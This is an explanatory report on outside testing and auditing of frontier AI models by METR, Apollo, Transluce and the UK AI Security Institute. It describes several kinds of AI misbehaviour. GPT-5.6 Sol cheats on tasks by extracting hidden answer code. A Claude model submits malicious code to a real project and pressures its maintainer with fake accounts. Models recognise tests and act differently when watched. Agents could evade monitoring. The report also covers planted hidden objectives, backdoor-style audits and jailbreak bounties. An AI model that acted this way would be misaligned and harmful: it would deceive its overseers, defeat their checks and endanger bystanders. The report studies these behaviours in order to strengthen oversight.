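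## Letting outsiders test a model directly

AIUC attacks a finished agent and decides whether to certify it. Other outsiders test the underlying model, often before its release, and publish a report instead of issuing a certificate. The report's usefulness depends largely on terms that the testers and the developer agree on before testing starts.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) says OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

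OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the end of training, and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text it generates while working through a problem. All of this access was through an API, a connection for sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, so METR didn't need the weights. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

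Outside testers may have very little time. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR ran five tasks to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

How much of its ability a model shows in a test depends partly on its harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and controls when it retries. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress but never finish it in a simpler one. Results also depend on how much text the model is allowed to process. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million fragments of text in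 a test of hacking ability, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so even the higher scores were a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

OpenAI asks testers to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is reasonable, since the company knows how to get good work out of its models, but it makes testers rely partly on the company they are testing. METR also has its own harness and tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours.

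GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
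| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR sensibly refused to treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. The main conclusion about ability therefore depends more on OpenAI's figures than on METR's own measurement.

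OpenAI's reviewers then read the draft. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusions or soften any language. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

Under Anthropic's slightly different terms for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers can take the published text as METR's view under either arrangement, but they can't infer much from the absence of a bad finding. They also need to check which version was tested, because METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, more than six weeks before publication, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

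### What each kind of access can answer

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity. Most real arrangements fall between the two, and each additional kind of access lets a tester investigate new questions.

| Access | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | What can a customer, or an attacker posing as one, make it do? |
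| A version with fewer safeguards | What could the model do if someone got past its safeguards? |
| Raw reasoning text | Did it break a rule on purpose, and did it suspect a test? |
| Power to edit the reasoning or retrain the model | Would it act differently if it suspected nothing? |
| Weights and internal activity | Does it register something that it never writes down? |
| Training data and earlier checkpoints | What taught it a behaviour, and when did the behaviour appear? |
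| Internal monitoring records and staff | Has it misbehaved inside the company, and would anyone notice? |

A test of a model's safeguards and a test of its capabilities can give very different results. The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, which is a finding about the safeguards. To learn how much damage the model could do once they are bypassed, a tester needs a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task.

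Outsiders can run some tests without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR carried out on models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), without the developers' involvement. But outsiders who work this way usually can't test a model before its release or interview the developer's staff.

Outside testers can arrive too late even when the developer helps them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its public release. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, gives the example of a recent security incident at Hugging Face that began much earlier in development than outside testing usually does. It adds that many risks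 depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which aren't part of the model. Apollo does this kind of testing and so has an interest in getting more access, but readers don't have to trust it to accept the point about timing, since a test of the final checkpoint can't prevent something that has already happened.

### Searching for an objective someone has hidden

It is hard to measure how much access helps, because nobody knows what there is to find in an ordinary model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, solved this by planting a hidden objective in a model. They taught the model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training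 had never rewarded.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the weights and the training data, and all found the hidden objective. Between them, they searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can try to label. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not find the objective.

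This result suggests that outsiders need deep access. It is often taken as proof, but the experiment was very small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the black-box team. The three successful teams also got both the weights and the data, so their success can't show which of the two a developer should share first. Searching the training data works well when somebody has recently put the answer there, but a harmful objective that arose by accident might not leave such an obvious trail.

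*AuditBench*, a larger test by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models were trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates them, so researchers can compare how well it does with different tools. It did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but some that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent much.

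This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but the two experiments had different investigators, and a skilled team with several days may get more out of a model's internal activity than an agent can. *AuditBench* does undermine the assumption that more access automatically produces a better investigation; investigators who get the weights also have to know how to use them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

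On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies to verify the slowdown. He promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in Scientific American. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

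Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR may publish its results and doesn't accept payment for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what readers can expect from this level of access. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers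 know where they have to trust METR on the substance.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their jobs vary a good deal:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control.
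- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

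Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, since a company that debugs OpenAI's training runs for OpenAI's staff is at best a borderline third party.

None of the four seems to have the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Mowshowitz, who praises the choice of partners, agrees. Apollo describes its own access as scoped. Transluce, one of the evaluators, gives the clearest account of the restrictions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

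Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, will start in early December. They will be able to use a few models, read raw reasoning, and examine selected internal tests and many records from earlier training runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of non-public information.

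The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to come from internal use. The public might not hear of a problem, but somebody with authority over the company should, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

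Apollo has accepted a different restriction. Its team can talk to OpenAI's employees, but it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against publishing misremembered remarks, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what may be the most useful source. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

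Chiodo is equally worried about what happens once auditors have access. Those who work in the company's offices can befriend its staff and then have to criticise their friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator would probably struggle to follow both pieces of Chiodo's advice completely, because short assignments with changing teams would weaken friendships but also take away much of the time people need to learn how a company really works.

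### What developers want to keep back

Anthropic says that some of its information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before assessors publish them. Publicly describing a flaw in a safeguard does help anyone who wants to exploit it before the company fixes it. METR also accepts the case for confidentiality and considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets.

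Critics mostly distrust how companies will apply their reasons for redaction. Amodei said Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact at all has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". It can be hard to tell whether a company is withholding information from competitors or hiding an unfavourable finding, because a training detail that would help a competitor may also be the best evidence that the training went wrong.

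More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for full editorial control and openness about methods, findings and access. The signatories also want companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. This would be a useful check on redaction, because if two teams reach different conclusions from the same evidence, a reader learns that the evidence is ambiguous even without seeing it.

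A company can also keep information from the public while sharing it with an evaluator. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes that evaluators handle sensitive material in isolated environments, and that they get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it. This answers much of the confidentiality argument, but each additional person who sees a company's secrets could still leak them or take a job at a competitor. OpenAI's protocols cover secure on-site work and cooling-off periods, which suggests that it considers these risks manageable.

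### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave with real users if the model can tell it is being tested. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic looked for transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. This differs from measuring suspicion alone, because a model can suspect a test without acting on it. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in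 which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on an older model, o3, shows how such an estimate could work. The researchers measured how often the model took covert actions, then removed the passages in its reasoning where it speculated about being tested. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison they inserted such passages, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If 24.2% is closer to how o3 would behave in real use, the ordinary test understated the rate by nearly half. That fraction can't be assumed to hold for a newer model, but other evaluators could repeat the method. They would need permission to edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't include.

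Reading a model's reasoning is less reliable than it used to be. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that examined its internal activity found unwritten suspicion in 6.5%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, described a similar change to Krywko. His team found that models adapt slightly to whoever they seem to be talking to, and give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

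METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because OpenAI had caught and reported the bad behaviour and so would probably notice something worse. METR added that it would worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. But Apollo tested the same model and found that it was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them just as well without writing it down, and its reasoning text alone isn't enough to tell which.

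If a model deceives its testers even when it suspects a test, they have little reason to expect better behaviour when it isn't being watched. Tests of ability also remain fairly reliable, unless the model deliberately underperforms. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would do this by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, although it showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those cases.

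### Tests that reach the real world

In July 2026 the UK institute was testing another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

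The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. Both choices can make a test more informative, for the same reasons METR asks for versions that don't refuse. But they also removed two of the usual barriers between a capable model and a stranger's software. The software's maintainer, unlike the institute and Anthropic, had never agreed to take part.

The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and belonged to someone unconnected with the test. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. The model may still have taken the target for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also described it as a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

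Cutting the model off from the internet would protect bystanders, but it would also make the surroundings less realistic and probably make the test easier to recognise.

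## Auditing a developer's safety claims and practices

Developers also make claims that nobody can check by testing a model. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the saved records of what its models did. The search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR.

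Unlimited access to the model would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake was in the company's search of its own records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The wider scan also found the four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it misses few incidents. By the same reasoning as for AIUC-1's clean tests, a scan that misses 53% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. An auditor could better estimate how many the scan misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

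### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to sabotage its work. This is true only if the monitoring covers the model's activity and recognises the sabotage, and someone steps in before the sabotage does much damage. A tester can check whether the monitor recognises sabotage by having a model misbehave while it is being monitored. Coverage and response depend on how the company has set up its systems and on what its staff do with an alert.

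METR had enough access to OpenAI's internal systems to estimate that the company's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If the monitoring recognised a hypothetical 90% of the bad actions in the traffic it covered, it would catch between 68% and 85% of them overall, and fewer if a model tended to misbehave more in unmonitored traffic. METR also found vulnerabilities that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim.

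The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. To find out whether a company followed its safety policy, an auditor needs dated test results and approvals, and has to ask staff whether the tests came before or after the decision. To check a claim about security, the auditor needs to know who can copy the model's weights and whether anyone would notice if they did.

Training records also matter in an audit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training that exposed a model's written reasoning to grading pressure. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad behaviour. A tester who saw only the finished model would not know how far to discount its reasoning.

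Developers never release some of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an internal model identified only as Model 2. Customers can't test Model 2, so everything they know about it comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic allows to examine it.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage and colleagues have made the fullest proposal for this kind of work. Brundage is at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, all of which do such work and could benefit from more demand for it.

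The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The proposal focuses on models whose weights stay private, so only some of it would apply to Granite.

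The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if the company stores it carelessly or ignores its own warnings. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. By that standard, an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent is incomplete evidence unless someone has also audited the model the agent uses.

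The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor has checked directly and how much a reader still has to take on trust. Audits at higher levels generally take longer and cost more.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What a reader still has to assume | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with some non-public information | That much of what the company told the auditor is true | The best existing practice |
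| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor, though less depends on its statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That any deception isn't sophisticated enough to survive much more direct checking | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to expose deliberate deception | Very little about the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

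Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. AAL-1 isn't a demanding baseline. They wrote that frontier auditing in the full sense they describe did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and that most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access or black-box API access. Still, they counted one of METR's reviews of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits.

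An AAL grades the audit rather than the company. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer's safety work is terrible, and that finding would be more reliable than praise from an AAL-1 audit. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's advertised level unless they also see the audit's conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become outdated and misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

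### What developers want from assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop these models, takes a narrower view. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions:

- In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. This could mean running its tests again, reviewing their design, or tracing the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe.
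- In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses different methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusion holds up.
- In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks.

Confirmation and robustness assessments clearly count as audits as Brundage and colleagues use the term, but supplementation mostly doesn't, because the assessor helps do the work instead of checking it.

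The two proposals differ most over who controls the assessment. The Forum expects developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It suggests lighter checks for models far from a dangerous level of ability and heavier ones for models near it. This uses scarce experts sensibly, but the developer's estimate of how dangerous its model is may be what needs checking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find a problem.

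The Forum also leaves broader auditing and regulatory compliance out of its report. Its assessors look mainly at severe risks and the measures that reduce them, so they could confirm a company's biological weapons tests without asking whether its managers usually act on bad results.

According to the Forum, someone who reviews only the design of a test won't catch mistakes that occur when staff run it. Repeating the test can expose them, but this requires a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

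### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that this was an increase from "very low" in the previous report.

Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others concern alignment. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to discover. A third group concerns what would happen if a model tried to cause harm. Anthropic is less confident about this, and says that catastrophic harm from such undiscovered misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

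Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

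Given these criticisms, the conclusion depends mostly on the claim about covert capabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model could do serious covert harm, a 10% chance that a model with that ability would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The combined risk is 0.25%. If the next model certainly has the ability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%, twenty times as high. METR's agreement therefore can't be extended to a more capable model without a new assessment.

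The limits of what models can do are also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in a preliminary evaluation, it couldn't put an upper bound on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. These tasks don't directly measure covert sabotage, but they show that some tests are close to the highest level of ability they can measure.

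The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, but doing so made the published case look stronger than it was. METR's review partly corrected this by telling readers that the withheld evidence suggested weaker monitoring, although they still can't judge how much weaker it is.

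METR had reached a similarly divided conclusion in May about a different part of Anthropic's previous report, on the risk that models could automate research. METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because there were no public reports of the model automating any important field. Anthropic responded with planned changes to the report, and METR published a second review covering those changes.

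In both cases METR agreed that the risk was low, but it trusted that conclusion more than the argument for it. This should worry anyone who expects to rely on the same kind of argument when models are more dangerous.

### Where the review falls on the scale

The October review is AAL-1 at most, because the reviewers ran no tests for it, interviewed nobody and checked no underlying records. Its broad subject, which included how Anthropic monitors its own use of models, might otherwise suggest AAL-2. The reviewers could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but they usually could not have told whether a figure in the internal report was wrong. The Forum calls this way of examining an argument a "holistic review", which fits better than "audit".

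METR has had more to work with on other occasions.

| METR's review | What METR had to go on | Probable level |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | AAL-1, according to Brundage and colleagues |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Redacted passages, an internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | AAL-1 |
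| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | AAL-1 at most |
| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |

Of the four, Brundage and colleagues single out only METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The placement of the other three is a judgement based on their descriptions. In the March review, METR (2026) could question Anthropic about its evidence, which is an advantage over reading a finished document. The November work comes closest to AAL-2 because it depended less on Anthropic's statements, but it covered a single risk, and AAL-2 calls for a broader review of the company.

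Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording and details of method but no conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the newer terms for the six METR staff in Anthropic's offices, the company can't veto their conclusions, though it can still require some redactions. METR could publish everything it wanted to in October but had seen very little, whereas by November it had seen a great deal but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

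### Checking a company against its own rules

A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its published safety framework requires. These frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and commit the company to further safeguards and risk assessments once a model crosses one. A reviewer can go through a framework line by line and check which tests the company promised, when it ran them, what the results were and who approved the next step.

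A model can pose little risk even if its developer has not complied with its own safety policy. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The low risk could reassure someone interested only in danger, but a compliance reviewer would treat the possible crossing as the main finding, because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it in time.

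A company can also pass an audit because its safety framework requires little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints about Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Another is that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally.

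One of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August involved unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. If those agents were running inside the company, and Calvin is right about the compliance framework, a reviewer could examine the whole episode and correctly find no breach of it. Anthropic disclosed the lapse anyway, so in this case its risk report revealed more than a compliance review might have.

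Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that promises a particular test may have to keep running it after it turns out to measure the wrong thing. But a pass against a flexible framework is less informative. Compliance reviews can even encourage weak frameworks, since a company that promises less can comply more easily.

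A reviewer can compare versions of a developer's risk reports to see whether its safety thresholds have changed. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its last two reports. Whether or not the changes were justified, readers need to know which threshold applied to interpret a claim that a model stayed below it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to measure a company against regulations and the best industry practice, as well as its own policy. Of the four kinds of risk they considered, they found that leading developers' frameworks fully covered only information security, so a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still neglect much of the other three.

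### The case against deep audits

Deep audits are expensive. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Brundage and colleagues accept that automation will remove only part of the cost of audits, and that careful developers could fall behind competitors that don't pay for them. But they argue that one good audit can save thousands of customers from investigating the same model, and can help a developer win business from governments and regulated industries. This argument is convincing for risks that customers care about, but less so for harm to people who aren't customers, so developers left to themselves would probably pay for too little auditing.

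Deeper access also raises the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already trust financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers with sensitive information, though a rival could use a leaked training method much faster than leaked accounts. For material too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues propose summaries written by AI. The auditor would then depend on a model, quite possibly one made by the audited company, to report the evidence accurately, and would need some way to compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

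Few organisations can do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum said in 2025, and METR wrote all four reviews in the table above. An auditor that returns to the same developer learns where to look, but if it misses something, nobody else is likely to notice. Familiarity hasn't made METR uncritical, since it disagreed with Anthropic in March about how far the models' awareness of being tested weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia, in which a group that understands models could work with specialists in security or corporate governance. Accenture's funding may bring in many more people, but they will need training. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

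The hardest objection to answer is that auditors don't yet have settled standards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The Forum adds that assessors' results are hard to compare without common standards for testing capabilities. An early audit could therefore give a company a report that looks respectable but means very little.

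Waiting for standards carries its own risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that approval before sale became mandatory for medicines only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Even good standards don't guarantee good audits, as the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed in financial auditing, a much older profession. In the meantime, auditors can limit the damage by stating exactly what they examined and what they took on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues did this at the top of their October review, disclosing that they had worked from a single document before saying that they probably agreed with it.

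## Paying outsiders to break a model's safeguards

A bug bounty brings in many more people than a review by a single team, such as METR's. The developer doesn't know most of them and pays only those who find a flaw.

In an ordinary software bounty, the flaw is a mistake in code or settings, and a good report lets an engineer reproduce it. Anthropic won't pay for a security report too vague to let anyone reproduce the flaw. OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration and up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical flaw in its software, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

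In a safeguard bounty, such as IBM's for Granite, the flaw is in the model's behavior. Suppose a researcher gets a model to explain one step in producing a toxin. No line of code is wrong, and the same prompt may fail on the next attempt. To fix this, the developer often has to retrain a filter, which may then block more harmless questions. Someone also has to decide whether the answer was dangerous. A sentence found in any textbook probably isn't dangerous and a complete procedure would be, but many answers fall in between, so the developer has to define "dangerous" before it can pay anyone.

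### What the rules reward

OpenAI's biology bounty uses a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse to answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI set ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer them all. It cut the number to five for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The left column lists the main rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

| Rule | What it leaves out |
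|---|---|
| The jailbreak must work on all five questions | One that works on four, unless OpenAI chooses to pay for it |
| One prompt must do all the work | An attacker who uses a different prompt for each question |
| It must work from a clean chat | Weaknesses that appear only later in a conversation |
| It must not trigger moderation | Harmful answers that reach the attacker but set off an alarm |
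| Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop counts | The same model in ChatGPT or behind an API |
| OpenAI vets the applicants | Skilled attackers with no record to show |
| A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings | Any independent account of the results |

Most of these rules are reasonable individually. A fixed set of questions, for example, lets OpenAI compare entries and avoids arguments about what counts as dangerous. But together the rules make the target very narrow, since a real attacker might need answers to only two of the five questions.

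In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won the original $25,000, or because it expected newer models to give more dangerous answers. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won.

OpenAI's other programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, is public. It launched in March 2026 and covers problems such as agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account bans (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, which excludes harmful behaviour that OpenAI could reduce only by retraining the model.

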